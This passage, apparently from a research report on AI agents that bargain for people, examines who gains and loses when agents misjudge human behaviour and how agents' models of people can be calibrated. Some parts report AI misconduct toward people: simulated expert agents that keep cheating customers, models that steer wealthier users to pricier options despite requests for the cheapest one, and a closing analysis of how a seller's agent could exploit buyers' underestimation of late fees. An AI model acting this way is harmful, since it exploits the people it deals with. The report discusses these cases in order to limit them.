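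An agent could instead show its guess, for example "You prefer fast delivery", and let the principal correct it, but people may not notice a wrong guess. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the rejected answer as their choice. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

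In the delivery example, if principals overlooked wrong guesses that often and accepted every correct one, their agreement would raise the agent's confidence only from 62% to 64%. An objection would be far more informative. People probably pay more attention to their own money than to unfamiliar text, and Wu cites studies of moral and political views in which participants noticed between a third and half of the swaps. It is still safer for the agent to ask an open question before showing a guess, and to state what the guess would cost, such as $12 more for delivery two days sooner.

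Showing a principal a wrong guess may even make it come true. In earlier experiments that Wu describes, researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces after people had chosen the one they preferred, and the swap influenced which faces those people chose later. A principal who accepts a mistaken guess about delivery might likewise start choosing fast delivery, and the agent would count each new order as evidence that its guess was right.

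## Who bears the cost when people and agents mix

A mistaken agent can lose its principal money, help the person on the other side, or hurt someone who never dealt with it. To find out who bears the losses, we need to track gains and losses separately for four parties: the principal, the counterpart, the operator (which runs the agent or the market it works in), and third parties (anyone else the error affects, such as a rival bidder).

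### An account for each party

Each party's gain or loss is its average payoff with the mistaken agent minus its average payoff with a calibrated one. These differences should add up to the change in total surplus. If they don't, a party is missing from the calculation. For example, when an agent offers a student 10 out of 100 instead of 30, acceptance falls from 85% to 60%, which reduces the average total surplus by 25. The principal loses 5.5 of that and the student loses 19.5.

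One party can be both principal and operator, as when a shop runs its own agent. A shop that rents an agent from a software company is only the principal. The table assumes a separate operator earns a fee on each deal and excludes that fee from the other columns.

The wrong guess in the table comes from a three-player guessing game with a £3 prize and a target of two-thirds of the average guess. Two people guess 30 and 20. A calibrated agent expects them to average 25, guesses 14 and wins. An agent that expects perfect reasoning guesses zero. The target is then about 11, and the person who guessed 20 wins.

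| Error | Principal | Counterpart | Third parties | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused offer: a student gets an offer of 10, not 30 | −5.5 | −19.5 | 0 | 25 fewer fees per 100 offers |
| Refused offer: a farmer gets an offer of 10, not 40 | −57.6 | −38.4 | 0 | 96 fewer fees per 100 offers |
| Wrong guess: zero, not 14 | −£3 | +£3 for the winner | 0 | 0 |
| Failed plan: the agent joins a stag hunt with someone who joins half the time | −1 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
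| Failed plan: 15 of 16 people follow the agent's advice to choose the highest effort | 0 | −$9 among the 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplayed auction: a person bids 10 too much | Same as operator | −0.5 | −4.5 for the rival | +4.5 |
| Misread wish: fast delivery for someone who prefers low prices | −3 | Gains the profit on the premium | 0 | One extra fee |

No party loses every time. The counterpart gains when the agent gives up a prize or trusts a partner too much. The bicycle buyer, for example, gained when the agent expected too much foresight. The operator loses only when deals fall through, and it gains from the last two errors. A figure for total surplus would not show who gained and who lost. Qian and colleagues give a similar warning about their trading game, in which groups with similar totals used very different strategies.

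### Which errors last

The operator usually decides whether to correct an agent, and it sees its own income more clearly than other people's losses. We might therefore expect operators to correct the errors that hurt them but leave the ones that make them money, though this is inferred from their incentives and is not an empirical finding.

Suppose a shop runs its own agent, each deal has $100 to split, and correcting the agent's model of people would cost the shop $10,000. With people like the farmers, the correction pays for itself after 174 offers. With people like the students, it takes 1,818 offers, and by then the students have lost about $35,000. If the shop instead runs sealed-bid auctions in which people overbid by 10, the correction never pays for itself, because it also reduces the shop's revenue by $4.50 per auction.

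Competition may not solve this, because a rival that explains the error to customers may not win their business. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, an economic theory paper, shows why. Suppose a shop sells a $100 printer for $60 and makes up the difference on overpriced ink, while an honest rival charges $100 and sells ink at cost. If the rival explains the trick, the customer can buy the $60 printer and get cheap ink elsewhere, so the rival has only helped the customer get a better deal from the other shop. The paper calls this a "curse of debiasing", which arises when customers can easily find a substitute for the overpriced extra. An auction site that warned people about overbidding could have the same problem, because bidders who understood the warning could stay with their current site and bid less.

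The argument that profitable errors outlast costly ones would be wrong if operators removed both kinds about equally quickly, without a law or lawsuit forcing them to. A researcher could check this by listing the known errors of several agents, working out how each one affected the operator's income, and comparing how long they lasted. The argument would also be weaker if customers noticed their losses and left, since an error that raises income this month could then reduce it next year. A costly error can also last if the operator never counts the deals it missed.

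Liability can change the incentive by making the operator pay for the other side's losses. In the market that Erlei and Meub simulated, experts could profit by giving customers the wrong treatment. When a rule required experts to solve each customer's problem, every customer was willing to use them, even in one-off meetings. Without the rule, the one-off market mostly broke down. The simulation included no people, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a rule.

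### From one dealing to a population

The loss per dealing matters more to someone who meets agents often and has no alternative. Let *a* be the share of a person's dealings that are with mistaken agents, and *L* the average loss in each one. The person walks away from a share *w* of them, which costs *c*, and sends an agent of their own to a share *d*, which costs *k*. All three costs are relative to dealing with a calibrated agent in person. The expected loss per dealing is then

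*a* × [(1 − *w* − *d*) × *L* + *w* × *c* + *d* × *k*].

For the students, *L* is 19.5 when 100 is at stake. If 40% of their dealings are with agents that offer 10 and they have no alternative, they lose an average of 7.8 per dealing. Suppose instead that they walk away from a fifth of those agents and find a human proposer. Human proposers left students about 17, which is 8.5 less than a calibrated agent would have, and searching might cost another 1.5, so *c* is 10. If they also send an agent of their own three times in ten, with *k* at 8, the expected loss falls to about 5.7. Only *L* and the 8.5 come from data; the other values are illustrative.

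Walking away helps only if the next offer is better. If every seller uses the same model with the same assumptions about people, the next offer will also be 10, and the buyer will have searched for nothing. People also have to realise they are getting a bad deal.

Having one's own agent doesn't guarantee protection either. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* distinguishes a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a customer borrows from the venue, from a "bring-your-own" agent. The two have different loyalties, so only the second clearly belongs in *d*. Even a loyal agent can be easy to exploit. Erlei and Meub's simulated customers mostly looked for low prices, and experts who weren't instructed to care about others kept cheating them through 16 rounds.

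The formula leaves out losses to bystanders. In the auction example, a person who always bids correctly still loses 4.5 on average when the other bidder overbids. The formula also leaves out the benefit of deals that would not otherwise happen. According to the MIT article, agents will make it worthwhile for people to compare insurance policies or negotiate a lease, tasks they once would have skipped. Such a person may end up 19.5 worse off than with a calibrated agent but still better off than with no deal.

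### Losses that people did not notice

In Project Deal, Anthropic tested whether people notice when their agent does badly. Agents for 69 of its employees traded in four parallel markets, only one of which led to a real exchange of goods. In two of the markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

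For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. The price differences only moved money from one employee to another. But people with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so the weaker agents probably missed some trades that would have helped both sides.

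The employees rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real difference in satisfaction. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes both models, and most of the deals they rated were hypothetical.

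Project Deal measured unequal outcomes, not whether agents overestimated people. Anthropic did not record what either model expected people to accept, and no person could refuse an offer because agents represented both sides. The same applies to *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a simulation in which users of weaker agents lost significant amounts to stronger ones. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Alekseenko and colleagues did measure whether models overestimate people, but nobody on the other side stood to lose from a wrong forecast.

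Project Deal is relevant to the incentive argument because principals who can't tell that their agent is doing badly have no reason to replace it. The operator may therefore lose no business even when an error hurts its own customers.

### Gains for people without an agent

Agents can also benefit the people they deal with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

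In the games with a delegate, people who never used it to make a proposal earned 21.6% more than people in earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than the people who did use it. This may be because the AI proposed bigger trades, of 12 or 13 chips compared with about 10 when people proposed trades themselves, and its accepted proposals created more value for the two traders combined.

The evidence for this benefit is weak. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the p-value rose to 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison groups also came from an earlier study. People chose whether to use the delegate, so those who played without it may simply have been better traders. When the AI was an advisor instead of a delegate, about as many of its proposals went through and they were almost as valuable, but people who played unaided earned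 no more than the earlier groups. Zhu, Thain and colleagues take this as a sign that self-selection explains at least part of the gain.

The experiment did not record the model's predictions of people's behavior, so it provides evidence about how gains were distributed but not about whether the model overestimated people's rationality. It shows that an agent can bargain for one person without making the others poorer. But the players could not tell which proposals came from an AI, and they might have refused more of those proposals if they had known.

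### When people know they face a machine

People treat a player differently when they think it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made all the decisions. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less.

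Players labelled as AI earned less mostly because they got worse terms, not because they were excluded from deals. When human-labelled players faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the first and 2.4 to the second. Players labelled as AI earned less even in deals that all three players accepted.

In half of the experiment's conditions, the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, as a commercial agent would. The gap was £0.15 a round with that description and £0.16 without it. The experiment was not quite precise enough to rule out a modest benefit from the description, but its result is much less encouraging than Fu and colleagues' finding that people accepted more offers from GPT-5.4 when another participant could receive its earnings. A person who sends an agent may therefore face a penalty even if the agent makes no mistakes.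 If the students in the population calculation lost 18% of the 25.5 they would get from a calibrated agent, the penalty would account for 4.6 of the 8 assumed for *k*.

That penalty might shrink as agents become more common, because it was nearly twice as large in groups where most players appeared to be human as in groups where most appeared to be AI. It did not shrink over ten rounds of play. Godazgar and colleagues studied one American online sample. They used no real AI, which isolated the effect of the label, but their results can't show how people would treat an agent that bargains differently from a person.

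People's expectations of machines also change how they play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player game in which the target was two-thirds of the average guess. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, and the share who guessed zero rose from 4% to 15%. Both models guessed 50, so the students overestimated the models, which is the reverse of the error this report covers.

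The students' mistake did not reduce their chance of winning. If two players guess 50, any lower guess by the third is closest to the target. Even a guess of zero wins, because the target is then 22. In the earlier example, the agent lost the prize by guessing zero. Two players can therefore misjudge each other to a similar degree when only one is worse off as a result.

Some of the change may have come from practice, because everyone played against the models after playing against people. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the comparable game against people had come first, the difference between the averages fell to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. But if the effect is real, an agent that learns from games between humans will expect people to guess higher than they do against it. An agent that overestimates how deeply people reason might then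 be less wrong about the people it plays than about people playing each other.

### Differences in income, education and experience

An agent that knows its principal is rich may spend more of their money. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the profiles and emails of 32 invented people and had them recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The requests were identical and did not mention income. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier people. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest price differences, $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

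On average, the models recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy people and $51 less for poor people than the flights they recommended without any personal information. Wealthy people may prefer a better seat, so the higher price isn't necessarily a loss to them. But some models still took wealth into account when the person had asked for the cheapest option, which is harder to defend. In one such case, a model recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was available.

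Priyanshu and colleagues measured differences in recommendations, not whether the models overestimated people's rationality. The error is closest to misreading what a person wants, since the agent treats being able to pay as wanting to pay. It also complicates the incentive argument, because no seller in the experiment paid for more expensive recommendations, yet more capable models did no better than others. An error can evidently persist without earning anyone money.

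Poorer or less educated people may be less likely to have an agent. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes the differences in power and opportunity that could result from unequal access to agents or from differences in their quality. Figures for agent use by education are scarce, but in the EU's official statistics for 2025, 49.0% of people with high formal education had used generative AI of any kind in the previous three months, compared with 22.3% of those with low education (Watanabe, 2026, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*).

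We can put these figures into the population formula if we assume that people send an agent to the same share of their dealings. With *L* at 19.5, *k* at 8, 40% of dealings with mistaken agents and nobody walking away, the highly educated group loses 5.5 per dealing and the less educated group loses 6.8, or 22% more. If *k* were above 19.5, because their own agents were poor or other people treated them badly, the highly educated group would lose more. Asking a chatbot a question is very different from letting an agent negotiate, so these losses only illustrate how unequal access could matter.

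The education gap may not last or carry over to agents. In 13 of the 16 countries Watanabe could compare, the ratio between the two groups' rates of use was smaller than it had been for the internet when overall use was similar. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which examined agent configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, finds that adoption in an occupation depends more on whether current AI tools can do its tasks than on wages or education. But people who share such files are unlikely to be typical of their occupations.

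Experience seems to help people in some settings but not in others. Business students got about 40% of the surplus when negotiating a price with GPT-5 in PieArena and about half in a job negotiation they had been coached for, although the two exercises differed in other ways. In sealed-bid auctions, people were still overbidding after 30 rounds. Strong reasoners also adjust differently to machines. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's study, about a third of them guessed zero against the language models, compared with about a tenth of everyone else, but only 12 students counted as strong reasoners.

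People who send agents need a different skill, the ability to give good instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each deal had a $4,000 surplus to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned more if their agents got more of the surplus.

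Results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves, even though everyone had the same goal. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents knew nothing about who had written their instructions. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. The researchers call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Like Project Deal, their experiment measures who got more but doesn't test whether the agents misjudged anyone.

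The two studies reached different conclusions about what helps a person get a better result. Imas and colleagues found that the instructions mattered and that better models made little difference. In Project Deal, the model mattered, while telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for those sellers' higher asking prices. The instructions themselves may explain the difference. Participants in the car experiment wrote a full strategy and could rehearse it, whereas the Anthropic employees gave their instructions in a short interview and could not step in once trading began.

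## How to give an agent a better picture of people

Methods for correcting an agent's picture of people range from a formula with one adjustable number to a language model trained on millions of human choices. An agent needs forecasts, often about strangers, that lead it to better offers and plans, so the most detailed model isn't always the most useful.

### Fitting a simple formula

The cheapest method is to take the quantal response formula and find the λ that makes people's recorded choices most likely. If *N*(*a*) people chose action *a*, the best-fitting λ is the one that maximises

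Σ *N*(*a*) · log P(*a*),

where P(*a*) is the probability that the formula gives to *a*. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, show that this sum has only one peak, so a computer can find the best λ easily. For a game about guarding targets, they got 0.55 from one set of players and 0.76 from another.

A few hundred choices can be enough, but they should cover several offers. Suppose the owner of the bicycle has records only for a price of $150, which 92.4% of buyers accepted. A formula based only on money fits that figure exactly with λ at 0.05. It then predicts that 62% of buyers will accept $190, so the agent expects to gain $56 on average and raises its price. Only 38% actually accept, and the agent's average gain falls from $46 to $34. Records from both prices would have shown that the formula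 also needs a fairness term.

A level-k model suits situations where people have to guess what others are about to do. Fitting it means estimating how many people reason at each level, which requires first-round choices from many players. If the model is wrong, many people will make choices that it predicts few will make. As Yang and colleagues point out, the model isn't useful when people see the agent's move before they respond, because they then have nothing to guess.

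### Plans that depend less on prediction

An agent can also choose a plan that works tolerably well across a range of human behaviour. The most cautious way to do this is to pick the action with the best worst case. Suppose the agent may be facing either the American students or the Kenyan farmers from the ultimatum experiments. Whichever group it faces, it earns an average of at least 36.4 by offering 30, at least 54 by offering 40, and exactly 50 by offering 50, so it offers 40. It needs to know how likely each group is to accept each offer, but not which group it faces.

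The weakness of such a plan is hard to see in an agent's records because it causes missed gains, not refusals. When the agent offers students 40 instead of 30, it loses 5.5 each time, yet 90% of the students accept. The failure is easier to see if the range leaves out some people altogether, because a group of them will refuse far more often than in the worst case the agent planned for.

A fixed rule, such as always offering half, needs no data on how people behave. Everyone in both groups accepted 50, so an agent following the rule earns 9.5 less per student and 7.6 less per farmer than it would with the best offer. But the agent needs an accurate estimate of the surplus. If the bicycle agent estimates that a buyer values the bicycle at $200, it asks $150 as an equal split. A buyer who values it at $140 refuses, although a price of $120 would have left each side $20 better off. When the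 rule is too generous, nearly everyone accepts, and an agent that never tries another offer can't find out whether a lower one would have done as well.

### The security-patrol experiments

Researchers compared several of these methods on people in experiments about security patrols. Los Angeles International Airport began using software to randomise its patrols in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals followed in October 2009. The software assumed that attackers would study the schedule and then pick the target that was best for them.

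If guards cover a target with probability *x*, attacking it is worth

*x* · *P* + (1 − *x*) · *R*

to the attacker, where *R* is the reward for succeeding and *P* is the penalty for getting caught. A schedule built for a perfectly rational attacker can leave that attacker almost indifferent between targets, which makes it fragile in the same way as the $183 price for the bicycle.

Suppose one guard protects two gates. An attacker gains 5 by succeeding and loses 5 by getting caught. The defender loses 10 if an attack on gate A succeeds and 2 if an attack on gate B succeeds. If the guard spends half the time at each gate, the attacker's average payoff is the same at both. The standard method assumes that the attacker then chooses the gate that is better for the defender, so it predicts an attack on B and an average loss of 1. The table compares this schedule with three others.

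| Schedule | Time at gate A | Average loss with rational attackers | Average loss with λ = 0.5 | Average loss if everyone attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes rational attackers | 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Limits the damage from mistakes | 62.5% | 1.25 | 1.81 | 3.75 |
| Assumes quantal response with λ = 0.5 | 73% | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.70 |
| Best worst case | 83% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports an early test in which 218 people played 2,960 games. Guards covered three of eight doors, and players tried to pick an unguarded one, earning or losing 15 cents a point. The researchers compared the guard schedule designed for a rational attacker with their own schedule, COBRA, which does not use quantal response. COBRA prepares for any choice that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one. It also allows for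 anchoring, the tendency of people who have seen little of a schedule to assume that it covers every door equally.

In one set of payoffs, when players knew exactly how likely each door was to have a guard, the defender averaged −0.33 points with a version of COBRA and −2.19 with the rational schedule. In another set, where small mistakes by attackers did less damage, the rational schedule did significantly better than the other schedules, although Pita and colleagues later found settings for COBRA that beat it. A third set was zero-sum, so the attacker's gain was always the defender's loss. An attacker's mistake cannot hurt the defender in a zero-sum game, so a defender who overestimates attackers' rationality misses opportunities but takes no extra risk.

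Yang and colleagues extended a 2011 experiment to test quantal response with eight gates and three guards. They tried ten schedules on each of seven sets of payoffs, and 80 to 91 people played each game online. Three schedules based on quantal response significantly outperformed the rational schedule in six of the seven sets. They also significantly outperformed COBRA in five sets and the most cautious schedule in all seven. Two of the three differed only in the value of λ (0.55 or 0.76) and performed about equally well, so a rough estimate of λ was good enough.

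The plain quantal response formula doesn't allow for the possibility that people are drawn to the least guarded gate because they are most likely to succeed there. The third schedule came from a version that gives that gate extra weight. Yang and colleagues compared it with the other two schedules on four further sets of payoffs. In two of these, the other schedules gave the least cover to a gate where the defender stood to lose at least 6 points, and more than 10% of players attacked it. The third schedule covered that gate better, and nobody attacked it. A cluster of choices to which a fitted formula assigns low probability is a typical sign that the formula has left something out.

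*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, proposed MATCH, a method that does not model human decisions. MATCH limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. Mistakes that lose the attacker little, which people make often, can therefore do the defender little damage. The second schedule in the two-gate table follows this rule with a multiple of one. Across more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH significantly outperformed quantal response, even after researchers had re-estimated λ from plenty of data.

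Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by changing what the formula assumes attackers care about. Instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities, their version scores each target as

−9.85 · coverage + 0.37 · reward + 0.15 · penalty,

and puts this score into the quantal response formula. They learned the three weights from 33 people playing ten games. By this score, raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points deters attackers as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points, whatever the other payoffs are. Players may have been using a rule of thumb like this one. The new formula fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with eight for the old one.

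In a new experiment with 22 sets of payoffs, the fitted schedule did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one. Nguyen and colleagues then tried it on 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77. Even so, the fitted schedule beat the rational one in all 22 sets, significantly so in 19. Its lead over MATCH was smaller, as it did significantly better in six sets and significantly worse in three.

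The researchers also enlarged the game to 24 gates and nine guards. With weights from the smaller game, the fitted schedule had eight significant wins over MATCH and three losses. After they re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, it had 11 wins and one loss. This is good evidence for refitting a model when the setting changes, and the refitting did not take much data.

Much of the benefit came from describing people better, and a cautious plan can use the same description. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the new score and tuned its multiple, the fitted schedule's advantage shrank to five significant wins against MATCH's three.

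The wins also make the choice of method look more important than it usually is, because Nguyen and colleagues picked payoffs for which the methods produced different schedules. They dropped online players who failed to choose an obviously best gate in two check games, which removed some of the people most likely to make mistakes. Yang and colleagues told players only at the end whether their attacks had succeeded, so their experiment can't show how attackers would adapt to a schedule over time.

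### Models trained on human decisions

A fitted formula covers one kind of situation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many at once in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a description of the experiment and the person's choices so far.

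For people outside its training data, Centaur assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice they made, by our calculation from its average score. The figure was about 0.57 for specialised psychological models and about 0.56 for unmodified Llama. Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those it was trained on, including economic games. In one test, it predicted other players' moves in four such games with 64% accuracy when those players were people, but only 35% when they were artificial. People in the original study showed a similar difference.

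*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting a person's next choice is easier than producing realistic behaviour from scratch. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the payout rates swapping after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right in most rounds, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

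When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game by itself, it switched only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Unmodified Llama made worse predictions but switched more realistically. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had used the same game as evidence that Centaur behaves like people, partly because its average score of 54.1 was close to the human average of 52.8. Both results can hold because a model can score about as well as people do without choosing the way they do.

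Centaur's accuracy also depends heavily on data about a person's past choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of its advantage comes from patterns in these choices, and that without them it does worse than specialised models in some tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised models in all four tasks tested. It did best with the real instructions, so they still had some effect.

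This dependence is a serious limitation for an agent making one offer to a stranger, because the agent has no record of the stranger's past choices and needs a forecast that changes correctly when the terms of the offer change. Centaur may be more useful late in a long negotiation. An operator can test Centaur by scoring its forecasts on people's first choices alone, and by having it play through whole negotiations to see whether it refuses offers as often as people do.

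*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a different objection, that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought. An agent's operator can accept that if the predictions are good, and Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator doesn't have to explain anything. But without a mechanism, the operator has less reason to trust predictions about a new situation. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory differed considerably from people's. That could matter for a plan that relies on people remembering what to do.

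### Adjusting a general language model

Describing to a language model the people it should imitate takes less work than changing the model itself. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used survey data on 1,000 Americans, including measures of altruism, patience and dislike of having less than others. They gave each person's scores to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had the models play the ultimatum game with 100 coins.

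The models accepted almost any offer above 20 without these personas, but with them, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The best personas cut the statistical distance between the models' responses and people's by 58% to 69%, but cut the distance between their offers by only 14% to 33%. A seller's agent mostly needs to predict responses, so it would benefit from the larger improvement.

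The operator still needs data from real games to choose the personas. GPT-4o and Claude imitated people's responses best with all 21 survey measures, while Gemini did better with six. The researchers surveyed different people from those whose play they were trying to match, so the study can't show whether a persona predicts what the person it is based on would do.

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) use shorter descriptions, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", and search for the mix that best reproduces recorded play. Their data cover 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly in classrooms, in ten roles from eight games. With no description, GPT-4.1 generally made only one or two different choices in each role. When given scores for risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, it reproduced most of the variety in human play.

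Jackson and colleagues fitted a separate mix for each role, so the close match doesn't show that the method can predict a game without data. To test that, they fitted a description to each person's play in all but one game and used it to predict the remaining game. The errors were 11% larger than those of a statistical model that had learned from other people's play in the same game, compared with 43% larger when the prediction was a randomly drawn person's choice. The 11% figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the number of traits that worked best for each game, which an operator would not know in advance.

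Both studies count against Teo's claim that language models lack the human deviations from theory, though neither closed the gap completely. The first fault an operator using this method should look for is too little variety among the simulated people. If they all accept every offer above 20 and refuse everything below it, the agent will learn that acceptance jumps at 20, when it needs to learn how acceptance changes gradually with the size of the offer.

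### Running a trial

Whatever the method, the operator should test the agent on real people before relying on it. The participants should resemble the agent's future users, have real money at stake and know that they are dealing with an agent, since people may respond differently to machines. Before the test, the operator should record the agent's forecasts, such as the share of people who will accept each offer. A randomly chosen group should get offers of a near-equal split instead of the agent's offers, to show whether the agent's model of people improves on a simple rule.

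The agent should also vary its offers at random during the pilot, because it can't learn about offers it never makes. The closer the decision, the more people the pilot needs. With the students, offering 10 would beat offering 30 only if more than about 66% accepted. If 60 of 100 students accept 10 in a pilot, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so either offer could still be better. If 240 of 400 accept, the range narrows to between 55% and 65%, and the operator can rule out the lower offer.

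On average, each of those 400 offers would give the students 19.5 less than an offer of 30, so the operator should compensate them. The operator can detect some bad offers much sooner. With the farmers, an offer of 10 earns the most only if at least 64% accept it. If that many did, five refusals in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so the operator can drop the offer after five straight refusals.

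The log should record every offer, the response and what each side gained, and it should include people who left without answering. For joint plans, it should show who failed to do their part, when, and whose completed work was wasted as a result. The operator can use these details to see whether failures happen independently or together, then refit the model and test it on people whose data was not used to fit it. Because people change with practice, as they did in bargaining with GPT-5.4, the operator should keep logging and refitting after launch.

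A forecast can match the overall results exactly and still be badly wrong for some people. Suppose 90% of an agent's counterparts behave like the students and 10% like the farmers, and the agent knows only the combined acceptance curve. Its best single offer is 30, which about 82% accept, as it expects. But 48% of the farmers refuse, compared with 15% of the students, and both the agent and the farmers would do better if it offered the farmers 40.

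Sorting people by age or nationality may not reveal such groups. The operator should also look for what the people the model predicts worst have in common. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, no description brought the average error below 10% of the range of options for 448 of the 1,734 people with enough data. An agent could fall back on a near-equal offer for people like these.

### When an accurate model works against people

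The same information can help an agent take advantage of people. Yang and colleagues criticize schedules that assume rational attackers for failing to exploit attackers' known weaknesses, and Pita and colleagues report that exploiting the anchoring bias can greatly improve the defender's results. Few people would object to using these methods to protect an airport, but a seller's agent can also use them on customers.

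Suppose a buyer values a service at $105. The seller can offer a plain contract at $100, or one at $90 with a $40 fee for paying late. Half of buyers pay late, so the fee costs them $20 on average. But buyers put their own chance of paying late at only a quarter, so they expect to pay $10 in fees. They therefore expect the second contract to cost $100, when it costs $110 on average.

An agent that thinks buyers are rational has no reason to offer the second contract, because it expects them to see the full $110 and refuse. A calibrated agent knows buyers will find it as attractive as the plain one. If late payment does the seller no harm, this agent earns $10 more by offering the second contract, and the buyer loses $5 instead of gaining $5. So this buyer is better off with an agent that overestimates their rationality, unlike the student who received an offer of 10.

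The agent can also widen the gap between what buyers expect to pay and what they actually pay. For every dollar it adds to the average fees buyers pay, it can cut the price by 50 cents without changing the total they expect. With a price of $80 and a late fee of $80, buyers still expect to pay $100 but pay $120 on average.

Cases like this support the view that agents should treat people as rational even when they aren't. On this view, doing so respects people because the agent takes their choices at face value and doesn't look for their weak points. It also protects them, because an agent can't plan to profit from mistakes it doesn't expect.

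However, that protection is unreliable. An agent that believes buyers have already counted the whole fee sees no need to warn them, and it will leave the fee in if the seller's standard contract includes it. An agent that learns from sales can also learn to exploit buyers' mistakes without any theory of them, by trying contracts with and without the fee, finding that they sell equally well and keeping the one that brings in more. An agent can also respect buyers without overestimating them, just as a shop assistant who knows that customers underestimate a fee can tell them so and let them decide.

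A better safeguard is to limit what the agent may aim for, but some obvious limits are too weak. An agent that gives a buyer's dollar half the weight of the seller's still prefers to charge a $10 fee, because it counts the seller's gain as $10 and the buyer's loss as $5. Only equal weight removes the agent's advantage from charging the fee. Banning contracts that buyers would refuse if they understood them protects a buyer who values the service at $105, but not one who values it at $130, who would accept a cost of $110 but could have had the plain contract for $100.

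A tighter limit is to credit the agent only with money the buyer expected to pay. Both contracts then count as $100, and the agent gains nothing by raising the fee and cutting the price. A small penalty for any difference between the expected and actual cost would make it prefer the plain contract. To apply this limit, the agent needs an accurate model of the buyer's mistake, because an agent that assumes buyers are rational would predict no difference to penalise.

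The operator can measure that difference in a trial by asking buyers, just after they sign, how much they expect to pay in total, and later comparing their answers with their bills. Telling buyers that the average customer pays $110 may also help, but those who underestimate their own chance of paying late may assume the average doesn't apply to them.

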